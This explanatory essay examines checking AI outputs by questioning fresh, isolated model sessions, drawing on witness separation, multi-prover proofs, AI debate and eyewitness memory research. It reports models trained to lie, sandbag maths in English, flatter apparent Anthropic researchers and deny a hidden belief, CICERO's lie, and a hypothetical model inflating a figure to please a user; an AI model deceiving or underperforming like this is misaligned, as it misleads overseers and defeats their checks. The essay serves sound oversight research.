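# Checking an AI's claims in isolated contexts: what theory, forensic evidence and experiments show

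## What it means to check a claim in an isolated context

Context isolation is a way of checking an AI language model's output. The overseer, who may be a person or another program, opens a new session of a model and asks about the output there, without including the conversation that produced it. The idea borrows from older human practices, such as police interviewing witnesses separately and scientific journals sending papers to reviewers who did not run the experiments. How well it works for AI models depends mostly on where a false claim comes from.

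Suppose a city official gives a model a spreadsheet of bus journeys and asks for a two-page report. Monthly journeys rose 24 per cent, from 50,000 to 62,000, but the report says 34 per cent and credits a new timetable for the large increase. The official asks in the same conversation whether 34 per cent is right, and the model says it is and describes how it compared the two years. The official then opens a new session, pastes in the same spreadsheet, asks for the percentage change and gets 24. Both answers came from the same model, and only the text it was given differed. In practice, models often catch such mistakes when asked in the same conversation, and sometimes a new session repeats them.

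### Context, weights and sessions

That text is the model's context. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, the term covers "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response". It includes the developer's instructions, every message so far, any documents, the results of tools such as web search, and the reply itself as the model writes it. Each finished reply becomes part of the input for the next turn.

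A model has no separate recollection of having written anything. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so the software behind a chat window has to resend the earlier conversation with every new message. Anthropic tells developers that the earlier turns attributed to Claude need not have come from Claude. When the official asks about the 34 per cent, the model therefore receives one long document containing the instructions, the spreadsheet with data that contradict the figure, a report that states the false figure as fact and builds an explanation on it, and finally the official's short question.

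Even in the same conversation, a model may not see everything that came earlier. Many models write out private reasoning before they reply. Anthropic's interface keeps that reasoning in the context by default on recent Opus and Sonnet models, but strips it from earlier turns on older ones and on all Haiku models. When a conversation nears the size limit, an application may also ask the model for a summary and replace the history with it. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns that this step can lose details. A summary of the bus conversation could easily keep the 34 per cent and drop the spreadsheet.

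Anything a model uses to answer a question that isn't in the context comes from its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Every session of a given model runs on the same weights, so a new session has the same general knowledge, arithmetic skill and habits as the old one, but none of the earlier session's content. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) distinguishes this from a person returning to a problem with a clear head. Whether a second or a year passes between sessions makes no difference to a model. If a fresh session does better, the improvement must come from the removal of information.

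An isolated context, strictly, is a new session that contains only what the overseer passes into it. A new chat in a consumer product may not meet this definition. With its memory feature on, ChatGPT can bring details from past chats, files and connected apps into a new conversation, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Even a "temporary" chat can draw on existing memories unless the user selects the unpersonalized setting before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Claude Code, a coding agent, reads standing notes from files in the project, and an earlier session may have written those notes. An overseer who wants an isolated context therefore has to check what the software adds automatically.

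### Three ways to use a fresh session

The most familiar procedure is to review the finished work. In Song's version, the user discards the conversation and gives a new session only the final piece and a standard request to look for factual errors, contradictions, poor fit with the intended setting, passages that readers could misunderstand, and omissions. For the bus report, the reviewer receives the mistaken 34 per cent figure and the timetable explanation attached to it, but not the official's instructions or the model's reasoning. Unless the official also sends the spreadsheet, the reviewer can catch the mistake only if the report happens to print the two monthly totals. Users can choose how much to send, and Song's experiment included a reviewer who saw the original request as well as the work, to test whether knowing the request helps or hurts.

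An overseer can instead have the underlying question answered again from the start, in a context that contains the spreadsheet and the question but not the first answer. This is what the official did in the example. The wording of the question matters more than people tend to expect, because a request such as "please confirm the 34 per cent rise" includes the first answer. The overseer must also compare the two answers, which is trivial for a percentage but much harder for the claim that the timetable caused the rise, where two sound answers might differ in emphasis, length and what they leave out.

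The third procedure is to question several separate copies of the model and compare their answers. Each copy receives the questions and whatever material the overseer thinks it needs, but not the other copies' answers. The isolation ends as soon as the overseer tells one copy what another has answered. This procedure doesn't require an original claim to check, because the evidence is how far the answers agree. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) mentions consistency tests across a system's outputs as one existing technique for detecting deception from external behaviour.

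### Errors and lies

A false figure may be a mistake or a lie, and it reads the same either way. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. In the paper's example, a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence as a reflex, with no belief behind it.

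Their definition does not require an intent to deceive, but it does require the model to know that the statement is false in the same context where it makes it. This makes it hard to catch lies with a fresh session. When the new session answers 24, the official learns that the model can do the sum, but not whether the first session had the right figure and reported another. Suppose that in the first session the model had worked out 24 per cent in its private reasoning, noted that the official was hoping for something above 30, and settled on 34. That would be a lie, but the evidence for it would be in the reasoning, which the fresh session does not see.

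Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they apply the word whether or not a system literally has beliefs or goals. One of their cases is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy*. After its infrastructure failed for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Under their definition, one wrong percentage is weak evidence of deception, but a long run of reports whose mistakes all pleased the official would be stronger evidence. An overseer could establish that pattern from the outputs alone.

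### Causes in the context and causes in the weights

Isolation acts on the cause of a false answer, whether the answer is an error or a lie. That cause can be in either of two places, and one of them is the context. In the bus example, causes in the context could include the 34 per cent figure itself once it is on the page, a leading question from the official ("it was over 30, wasn't it?"), or a line in the instructions saying that the timetable contract depends on good numbers. Removing that text removes its influence. Isolation also removes the influence of where the work appears in the conversation. Models tend to judge an action more kindly when it appears as their own earlier turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency by showing models the same action in a fresh context.

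Other errors come from the model's weights rather than the conversation. Suppose the report also gives the city's population, which was not in the spreadsheet, and the model supplied a figure from its training that is ten years out of date. A new session has the same weights and will probably supply the same number. If the official opens ten more sessions, they may well all agree.

Cooney and colleagues studied lies that came from a model's instructions, and then used training to move a behaviour from the context to the weights. In the first part, they picked trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it believed the right answer. They then asked the same questions under prompts that pushed it to lie through pressure, roleplay or direct orders. Removing such a prompt restores the correct answer, which the choice of questions more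 or less guarantees. In the second part, they wrote instructions describing a hidden behaviour, collected a model's responses under those instructions, and had another model tidy the responses. They then trained the model on the responses without the instructions, and it kept the behaviour. One of the resulting models assumes that every user is a woman. It chooses feminine forms when translating a first-person sentence into French. When asked whether it believes the user is male or female, it writes in its private reasoning that it knows the user is female, then replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Starting a fresh session does not remove the behaviour, because every session starts from the altered weights.

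The two kinds of cause can't be fully separated, since every answer depends on both the weights and the context. Another model in the same study gives uncritical praise when the user appears to be a researcher at Anthropic, and balanced feedback to everyone else. This habit is in the weights, but its trigger is in the context, so a fresh session would get balanced feedback if the overseer happened to omit the user's employer. A third model underperforms on mathematics questions in English but does normally well in any other language. An overseer who questioned fresh copies of it in English would supply the trigger every time.

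For practical purposes, a cause is in the context if removing some text, with the weights unchanged, changes the answer. One changed answer is weak evidence of this, because models usually answer with some randomness, and the same context can yield 24 on one attempt and 34 on the next. Song ran every condition three times to allow for this. If the change persists over repeated attempts, the removed text is probably the cause. If the answer stays the same, the overseer can't tell whether the claim is true or both sessions got it wrong for a shared reason. Isolation can remove causes in the context but not those in the weights, and most of the disagreement about its value is about which of the two causes the failures people worry about.

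### Separated witnesses

The comparison with witnesses is very old. In the story of Susanna (*Daniel, Chapter 13*, US Conference of Catholic Bishops, online), two elders serving as judges threaten a married woman, and when she refuses, they accuse her of adultery with a young man in her husband's garden. They testify together, and the assembly believes them and condemns her to death. Daniel, still a boy, has the two men separated and asks each under which tree he saw the couple. One names a mastic tree and the other an oak. They had agreed on the young man, his strength and his escape through the gates, but not on the tree.

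American federal courts use a version of Daniel's procedure under Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The current text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires a court to exclude witnesses from the courtroom at a party's request so that they cannot hear one another testify. Exceptions include the parties themselves and anyone whose presence a party shows to be essential to its case. In a note reproduced in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), the committee that drafted the original rule described its purpose as "discouraging and exposing fabrication, inaccuracy, and collusion". Separating witnesses can reduce inaccuracy because honest witnesses also shift their accounts towards what they have heard from others, an effect psychologists call memory conformity.

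For years courts disagreed about whether such an order applied outside the courtroom. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2023 settled this by letting judges also prohibit anyone from disclosing trial testimony to excluded witnesses, and prohibit those witnesses from seeking it out. The committee note in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023) quotes an appeals court's reasoning that earlier testimony can shape a witness's later testimony just as well when the witness reads it in a transcript as when they hear it in court. A new chat with an AI has the same problem if the memory feature is on, because information from earlier chats can still reach the AI.

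The comparison fails at one important point. Separated witnesses each saw the event, or were at least in a position to know whether it happened. The elders had been in the garden. If their story had been true, both would have remembered the same tree, but it was false, so each had to invent one alone. A fresh copy of a model has no access to the first session's reasoning. If the official asks it whether "it" consulted the spreadsheet before writing 34 per cent, it can only guess. Another copy may even make the same guess, since both have the same weights.

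A fresh session is more like an expert witness than an ordinary one. Rule 602 requires ordinary witnesses to have personal knowledge of what they testify to, but exempts expert testimony. According to the notes to the Vermont Supreme Court's *Promulgation Order Amending Rule 615 of the Vermont Rules of Evidence* (2026), courts commonly let experts remain in the room because they typically give an opinion on information that other people have supplied. A fresh session can likewise assess the spreadsheet, the report or anything else the official provides, and is only as well informed as that material allows. The official could also give it the transcript of the first conversation, including the private reasoning if the software has kept it. The fresh session could then comment on how the first one reached 34 per cent, but it would also read every argument the first one made for that figure.

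## What agreement between separated answers can prove

A second expert's agreement with the first strengthens a case only if the second could have reached a different conclusion. The same is true when a fresh AI session gives the same answer as the original session. The value of that agreement depends mostly on how likely the two sessions are to make the same mistake.

### The probability that an agreed answer is right

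Suppose each isolated run of a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and otherwise gives one of *m* equally likely wrong answers. With probability *c*, the second run repeats the first run's answer; otherwise it answers independently. The second run counts as repeating the first even without contact between them, for example if both give the same out-of-date population figure because they have the same weights.

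The two runs agree on the right answer when the first is right and the second either repeats it or gets there on its own. The probability of this is:

p × (c + (1 − c) × p)

They agree on a wrong answer when the first is wrong and the second either repeats the error or happens to land on the same one:

(1 − p) × (c + (1 − c) × (1 − p) / m)

Dividing the first expression by the sum of the two gives the probability that an agreed answer is right. Suppose *p* = 0.7 and *m* = 3. If the runs are independent (*c* = 0), the expressions are 0.49 and 0.03, and an agreed answer is right with probability 0.94. If *c* = 0.6, they are 0.616 and 0.192, and the probability drops to 0.76. If *c* = 1, the probability is 0.70, the accuracy of a single run, so agreement adds no evidence. As *c* rises across these three cases, the runs agree more often (52, 81 and 100 per cent of the time), so frequent agreement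 may be a reason for an overseer to trust an agreed answer less.

The table gives the probability that an agreed answer is right for other values, with *p* still at 0.7.

| Chance of repetition (c) | 1 possible wrong answer | 3 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When runs are independent, agreement on a precise figure is much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question, because two runs rarely produce the same wrong number by chance. But once the runs repeat each other 60 per cent of the time, the number of possible wrong answers hardly affects the strength of the evidence.

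When the two runs disagree, however, the second can't have repeated the first, so *c* drops out of the calculation. Shared mistakes therefore make disagreement rarer but no less informative. With the same *p* and *m*, each answer has a 0.44 probability of being right, and both are wrong in the remaining 12 or 13 per cent of cases.

Opening more sessions may not help. Suppose that on 60 per cent of questions every session repeats the first one's answer, as might happen with a habit in the weights, and that on the rest all sessions answer independently. Three matching answers are then right with probability 0.75, and ten with probability 0.71, slightly worse than the 0.76 for two. Ten independent answers would rarely all match, so when ten do match, it is usually on a question where every session repeats the first answer. If instead each new session had a separate 60 per cent chance of repeating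 the first answer, three matching answers would be right with probability 0.82. An overseer can't tell which of these situations they are in from the matching answers to one question.

Checking a cloud computation by running the same job on several servers assumes that the servers fail independently. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) call this a major drawback in *State of the Art Report*, since cloud services often run on near-identical hardware and software. Copies of one model are even more alike, so comparing their answers has a similar problem.

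An overseer can estimate *c* from questions with known answers. If *p* is 0.7 and *m* is 3, independent runs would agree 52 per cent of the time, so an observed rate of 81 per cent implies a *c* of about 0.6. The average hides a lot, though, because *c* is probably low for slips in arithmetic and close to 1 for facts that the model learned wrongly. (For pairs of different models, researchers have measured how far errors coincide, which a later section takes up.)

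### False alarms and missed errors

An overseer with many claims to check has to decide which ones to investigate. In an invented example, a team has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. It puts the question behind each claim to a fresh session and treats disagreement as an alarm. The second answer disagrees with 60 per cent of the false claims, which gives 60 alarms. Because the fresh session also makes mistakes, it disagrees with 15 per cent of the 900 true claims, which gives another 135 alarms.

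Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 60 out of 195, or 31 per cent. Recall is the share of false claims that the check finds, here 60 out of 100, and the other 40 pass. The check still reduces the share of claims that are false, from 10 per cent at the start to about 5 per cent among those that passed. But to get this benefit, the team has to look into 195 alarms, of which 135 are false.

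Precision depends heavily on how common false claims are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were false, the same check would raise about 155 alarms, of which 6 would be right, a precision of 4 per cent. If half the claims were false, as they might be in a purpose-built test set, precision would be 80 per cent. Recall is 60 per cent in every case. An overseer therefore learns little from an experiment's precision figure without knowing the share of errors in their own material.

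With a second fresh session, the team can trade precision against recall. If the two sessions err independently, raising an alarm only when both disagree with the claim increases precision to 64 per cent but lowers recall to 36 per cent. Raising an alarm when at least one disagrees increases recall to 84 per cent but lowers precision to 25 per cent. If the sessions share mistakes, these figures move closer to those of a single session.

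### Proofs from provers who cannot confer

So far we have assumed that the sessions can make mistakes but do not try to deceive the questioner. The elders who accused Susanna had planned their testimony, so their agreement on the points they had planned was worthless as evidence. In the 1980s, computer scientists worked out what a questioner can learn, under strict conditions, from witnesses who plan their answers together.

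Their starting point was the interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a mathematical statement is true, and the verifier asks partly random questions. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (Barak, Kalai and colleagues, 2024) sets out two requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover has more than a limited chance of getting a false statement accepted. The paper's definition sets that limit at one half, and repeating the proof *k* times in sequence lowers it to one in 2^k.

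*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) added a second prover. The two provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once questioning starts, they can't exchange messages or see what passes between the verifier and the other prover. The paper compares them to two suspects who "have worked long and hard to prepare a joint alibi" and now sit in separate rooms, unable to anticipate the questions. The paper's purpose was cryptographic. For example, it suggested that a bank customer could prove their identity with two cards, which the machine would prevent from communicating once both were inserted.

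*AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) describes a game that shows how the separation works. The provers claim that a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". For example, a formula might contain all eight clauses that use the variables A, B and C: "A or B or C", "A or B or not C", and so on up to "not A or not B or not C". Each clause rules out a different one of the eight possible combinations of values, so no combination satisfies the formula and the provers' claim is false.

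In each round, the verifier picks a clause at random and asks one prover for the values of its three variables. It then picks one of those variables at random and asks the other prover for that variable's value. The provers pass if the three values make the clause true and their two answers about the shared variable match.

Suppose the provers have agreed that every variable is true. This breaks only the clause "not A or not B or not C", which the verifier picks one time in eight. The prover who gets that clause can report three trues and fail at once, or change one value, say C, to false. If the prover changes C, the verifier has a one in three chance of asking the other prover about C and getting the contradictory answer "true". The chance of catching the provers is then 1/8 × 1/3, or 1/24 per round, and no other plan would make it lower.

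The argument works for any unsatisfiable formula of *k* clauses. The prover who answers about single variables is told only a variable's name, so its strategy is a fixed value for each variable. Choosing the values at random doesn't help, since the result is an average over fixed strategies. Any set of values makes at least one clause false, and the verifier picks a false clause with probability at least 1/*k*. The other prover must then either leave the clause false or differ from the first prover's value on at least one of its three variables, and the verifier asks about that variable with probability at least 1/3. Each round therefore catches cheating with probability at least 1/(3*k*).

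A prover that hears both questions avoids detection every time. Any single clause is easy to satisfy because only one of its three parts has to be true. The prover chooses values that satisfy the clause, then repeats the relevant value when asked about the variable. It can give the same variable the opposite value in the next round.

If separated provers falsely claim that a ten-clause formula is satisfiable, each round has at least a one in thirty chance of catching them. Their chance of escaping over 100 rounds is therefore at most (29/30)^100, about 3 per cent. Honest provers with a satisfiable formula never fail, so a single contradiction proves that the provers are not honestly reporting a satisfying assignment.

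Longer formulas need more rounds. If one clause in 1,000 fails, the verifier needs about 10,000 rounds for similar confidence. The PCP theorem avoids this problem by letting the verifier rewrite a formula so that either it is satisfiable or every choice of values fails at least a fixed fraction ε of its clauses. In the second case, the chance of catching the provers is at least ε/3 per round, however long the formula. An ordinary report doesn't come in such a form, so one false figure in forty pages affects only the questions that touch on it.

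### What the proof depends on

The questions have to be random, because provers who knew the clause in advance could agree on values for it. Investigators ask human suspects unanticipated questions for the same reason. The two questions must also overlap. Aaronson and colleagues proved that if the verifier draws each prover's question independently, several provers offer at most a modest advantage over one. In a formula with 1,000 variables, a variable drawn at random has only a 3 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a given three-variable clause, and when it doesn't appear, the verifier can't check one answer against the other. The verifier can restore some overlap by sending each prover a large batch of questions, for the same reason that two people in a large enough group probably share a birthday.

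The ban on communication between provers also covers messages passed through the verifier. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (Crépeau and Yang, 2018) illustrates this with a deliberately ridiculous protocol. The verifier sends one prover a random string, passes the reply to the other prover, and accepts if the other prover can produce the original string. The provers can succeed because the first one sends the string back and the verifier delivers it to the second. A careless proof would miss this and conclude that they must fail because they can't communicate. The paper's remedy is to give each prover its own verifier. The verifiers can share questions in advance but can't talk during questioning, and a final judge only reads the results. An overseer who words the question for a second session after reading the first session's answer risks carrying information between the sessions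 in the same way.

Memory matters when there is only one prover. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved that separated provers can establish exactly the same statements as a single "oracle", a prover that must fix its answers to all possible questions before the verifier starts. The verifier could put both questions in the game to such an oracle, which cannot adjust its answer about C to fit the clause it was just asked about. This is the closest formal counterpart to questioning fresh sessions of one model. A prover that remembers the clause when asked about the variable can adjust its answer, just as if it had heard both questions together.

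Fortnow and colleagues also found that sending questions together is a weaker check than sending them in turn. An earlier version of their paper had assumed otherwise, and two of its claimed results depended on that assumption. Their counterexample is a small game that two provers can win with probability at most 1/2. If they play it twice in succession, they can win both games with probability at most 1/4. But if each prover receives its questions for both games at once, they can win both with probability 3/8, by letting each answer depend on both questions. A later theorem shows that the chance of winning every game still falls exponentially as the number of games grows, though perhaps more slowly. By analogy, an overseer probably learns less from asking twenty questions in one prompt than from asking them in twenty separate prompts, because a model that sees all the questions together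 can make its answers fit together.

The verifier has to trust that the provers are separated. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, November 2026) presents a protocol for checking proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable. Such proofs can be exponentially longer than the formula, but the verifier's work grows only in proportion to the formula's length. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier ran several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional checker. But the paper warns that a verifier can check neither that a prover is memoryless nor that two provers are independent. It concludes that protocols of this kind can provide safety but not security. They are suited to catching faults, but not to stopping an opponent who may have a hidden channel.

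### What ordinary questions to a model lack

An overseer of AI models who controls the software has one advantage over that verifier. They assemble the context of each session themselves and can inspect it for leaks. Fresh sessions can then meet the conditions on communication and memory fairly well, though the conditions on the questions are harder to meet.

Shared weights don't weaken the verifier's protection in the game, although they greatly weakened the evidence from agreement in the formula. The proof allows the provers to agree on everything in advance, so it also covers two copies of a model. The verifier is protected because, if the claim is false, the provers have no consistent set of answers to agree on.

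Most false claims about the world require at least one false detail. In the bus report, a rise of 34 per cent would mean 67,000 monthly journeys instead of the true 62,000. Suppose the official asks one session for the journeys on each of the 20 routes, and another session for the journeys on one route picked at random. If the first session's figures add up to 67,000, at least one of them must be too high. But if both sessions inflate the same route by 5,000, their answers match. To catch this, the official has to check routes against the spreadsheet, and each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the inflated one. In the game, the verifier has the whole formula and checks every answer about a clause against it. The official needs the spreadsheet for the same purpose, and a second session can't replace it.

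Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that the classical results assume a computation with an exact mathematical definition, whereas an AI's work may depend on human judgement or the contents of the web. They treat these as sources that the verifier can consult only a few times. They cite a proof that no interactive proof system can handle every computation of this kind, because if the result depends on every consultation, the verifier would have to repeat them all. Their own protocols use one prover, and some work for "robust" computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the consultations go wrong. For example, a few bad route figures would not change the conclusion that bus use rose, but they could change the conclusion that it rose by exactly 24 per cent.

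Ordinary questions also tend to be ones that any prepared party would expect. Unlike honest provers in the game, honest sessions of a language model often contradict each other, because models answer with some randomness and the same words can mean different things. In the invented example, 15 per cent of the true claims set off an alarm for reasons like these. A contradiction between two sessions is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that anything was false.

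### Cross-examination in debate

Researchers at OpenAI added separate questioning to debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, because ambiguity was a problem. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. *Writeup*, a 2020 account of the research by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials with people in all the roles. One debater defended the correct answer to a tricky physics question and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes' reading.

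In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and steer attention away from weak points, so the team made debaters break their arguments into a few short claims, with each round narrowing to one disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous wording. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the trapped air, and an increase in that sense doesn't imply a spill. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the part under attack, and the honest one had 250 characters to explain the switch to a judge who didn't know the physics.

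Under the cross-examination rule, a debater can ask a copy of the opponent, taken from when it wrote the disputed text, a question of up to 200 characters. The copy has no access to anything that happened later, including which part of the argument is now under attack. The debater may ask it about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. Here the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the answer is "only the ice", they attack the step to the spill. If it is "both", they attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes. If the copies give different answers, they show the judge the contradiction.

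In complexity theory, the rule extends what debate can settle from the class of problems called PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. PSPACE is roughly what a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, while NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read. Adding a second prover to an interactive proof also extends its reach from PSPACE to NEXP. Debate has an advantage over the clause-and-variable game because the opponent chooses the questions. An opponent who knows which of 1,000 clauses is broken can ask about it immediately, while random questions might take thousands of rounds to find it.

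The practical evidence is more limited. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes, such as replaying the debate from an earlier round when an answer seemed to have changed to suit later events. They found the rule promising in several examples but did not measure how often it worked. They also worried that a dishonest debater might stay too vague for its copies to contradict one another, and that training could be unstable. In training, both debaters would be copies of the same model, so each would have to be unpredictable to its opponent while giving the same answers as its own copies.

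The hardest problem was arguments too large or confusing for either side to follow. Barnes played both sides in a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. Cross-examination is little help to a debater who doesn't know which part of an argument to question. If an argument of 1,024 steps contains eight scattered errors, halving it ten times leaves a single step, but a debater who has to guess which half to challenge each time ends up at a random step and finds an error less than 1 per cent of the time.

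Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020) and reported that they had no fix for it. Chen and colleagues add that debate assumes two equally able debaters, at least one of whom is truthful. Two copies of one model are equally able, but if the falsehood is in their weights, perhaps neither knows the right answer.

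## What happens when witnesses hear each other's accounts

Honest witnesses can mislead police by repeating what they have heard from one another, an effect called memory conformity. After the murder of the Swedish foreign minister Anna Lindh in 2003, police kept the witnesses together in a small room before interviewing them. One witness told the others that the attacker wore a camouflage-patterned military jacket, and several then gave officers that description. The police searched the area for a man in such a jacket and included the description in a national alert. Surveillance footage showed that the attacker had worn a grey hooded sweatshirt. Gabbert, Wright and colleagues (2012), in *Memory Conformity Between Eyewitnesses*, think the conversation in the room was the most likely source of the mistake.

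In a real case, investigators rarely know exactly what each witness saw, so they can't be sure which details a witness picked up from another. Psychologists avoid this problem in experiments by choosing what each witness sees.

### Two films of one scene

Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, showed pairs of people a film of a student returning a book to a university office. She looks for a pen to leave a note and finds a wallet with money in it. The researchers had shot the scene from two angles, and each member of a pair saw a different version but believed they had both seen the same one. Bartlett, Gawrylowicz and colleagues (2021), who reused the films in *The intoxicated co-witness*, report that only one version showed the title of the book and the student throwing a crumpled note into the bin. Only the other showed her looking at her watch and stealing money from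 the wallet.

Some pairs then discussed the event, while a control group did not, and everyone took a recall test alone. Of those who had discussed it, 71 per cent reported at least one of the two details that only their partner could have seen. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30. Hope and Gabbert, in *Memory at the Sharp End*, add that 60 per cent blamed someone for a theft they had not witnessed.

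The 71 per cent is hard to interpret without the control group's figure. A student revision page, MyTutor's *Outline the research conducted by Gabbert et al into the effects*, gives that figure as zero, but Bartlett and colleagues found a higher one when they tested 122 people. Half had drunk vodka and orange juice, which made no difference to conformity. When participants described the film in their own words, 60 per cent of those who had talked to a partner included a detail from the other version, as did 18 per cent of those who had not. On specific questions, the figures were 40 and 3 per cent. Some people probably guessed that a student alone with a stranger's wallet would take the money, but discussion still accounts for most of the reports of details from the other version.

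The student did steal the money in the scene both cameras filmed, so a participant who learned this from a partner and repeated it was right about the event. Both research teams treat the borrowed details as errors, but the participant's mistake was to report the theft as something they had seen themselves. Police would then count two eyewitnesses to a theft that only one person saw. In the formula for agreement between two answers, this raises *c*, the chance that the second answer repeats the first, without lowering anyone's accuracy.

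Witnesses become less accurate when a partner's account contradicts what they saw. In *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* (Kękuś, Szpitalak and colleagues, 2024), 36 pairs watched a silent film about an electrician who steals things while repairing appliances. Each person watched at home, and partners saw different versions. The electrician's cap was red in one and black in the other, and seven other details differed. The pairs then answered 12 questions together on a video call, four of them about details that differed, before each person took a test alone. They got 74 per cent right on differing details they had not discussed, but only 38 per cent on those where the partner had given the other version's answer.

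When people disputed their partner's answer during the call, they were later right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when they let it pass. This doesn't prove that objecting protects a memory, because someone who clearly remembers a black cap is also more likely to object.

### Politeness, trust and lost sources

In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues describe three reasons why a witness might repeat what another has said. The witness may privately disagree but go along to avoid an argument. They may decide the other person is probably right. Or they may come to remember seeing something they only heard about, because they have lost track of where the detail came from. Psychologists call the process of judging where a memory came from source monitoring.

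A witness may repeat a detail from someone else's account out of politeness, trust, or confusion about where it came from. Researchers can partly separate these causes by questioning witnesses in private and asking about the source of each detail. A witness who was only being polite should go back to their own version. One who trusts the other person will keep the borrowed detail but can say who supplied it. One who has lost track of the source will say they saw it themselves.

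Participants took the final test by themselves, so politeness alone can't explain the results so far. But they might still have wanted to seem consistent with what they had said in front of their partner. To test this, Wright and colleagues compared secret and public answers, and found large conformity effects in both.

In a 1996 experiment, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman separated conforming out of politeness from conforming out of trust by varying how much the answers seemed to matter. Participants picked a culprit from a line-up after hearing a confederate of the researchers give a wrong answer. Some believed that the results were only pilot data, and others that police and courts would use them. Participants who thought the results were important conformed less when the culprit was easy to recognise, but more when the task was difficult. In the easy version they knew the right answer and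 only had to decide whether to contradict someone, while in the difficult one they wanted to be right but did not trust their own memory. Telling witnesses how much their evidence matters may therefore make them less likely to agree out of politeness, but more likely to rely on each other when they are unsure.

Trust also varies with what people believe about the other witness. In a 2007 experiment, Gabbert, Memon and Wright told one member of each pair that they had looked at a set of pictures for twice as long as the other, although both had looked for equally long. Those who thought they had had less time were more likely to adopt their partner's details. In *Blame Conformity* (2015), Thorley showed 168 people a film in which a woman buys a stolen camera in a pub, then gave them a written statement from a supposed witness. Some of the statements blamed the wrong woman. A week later, just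 over 40 per cent of participants blamed her too if the witness was supposedly 21 years old, but fewer than 8 per cent did if the witness was supposedly 82. The two statements differed only in the witness's age and whether she was with her grandmother or granddaughter.

A confident witness is especially persuasive. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck he used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. One was confident that McVeigh had an accomplice with him. The other two did not mention a second man at first, but remembered him after talking to their colleague. Wright and colleagues report that the FBI now thinks the second man was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day.

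Studies differ on how often people lose track of the source. In the 2007 experiment, participants circled anything in their written accounts that they had heard from their partner but not seen. They circled about half of the borrowed details and claimed to have seen the other half. Paterson and colleagues tested people a week after the discussion and found that only 43 per cent of such judgements were accurate. But in *Reevaluating the potency of the memory conformity effect* (Bodner, Musch and Azad, 2009), participants traced most borrowed details to the right source when asked. Telling participants not to report anything they remembered only from the other source also reduced the effect substantially. Many had apparently been reporting everything they knew about the event, without claiming to have seen it all.

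The same disagreement runs through research on warnings, which can work only if people still know where a detail came from. Paterson and colleagues warned participants a week after the discussion that their partner might have misled them. Of those who got the warning, 28 per cent still reported at least one false detail, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. In a second study, an immediate warning did not help significantly either. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 studies of warnings. Hope and Gabbert give the average result as a reduction of about 50 per cent in reports of false details. For police, then, a warning is a poor substitute for keeping witnesses apart. (AI models working in groups also conform to one another, which a later section takes up.)

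### The misinformation effect over fifty years

People can pick up false information after an event in several ways, including by talking to another witness. In the usual experiment, participants see an event, receive false information about it, often in a written account or a leading question, and then take a memory test. The misinformation effect is how much less accurate they are than people who received no false information. *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* is a meta-analysis of 480 studies published between 1975 and 2025, with 59,079 participants in total. It found an average effect of *g* = 0.735 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.663 to 0.808).

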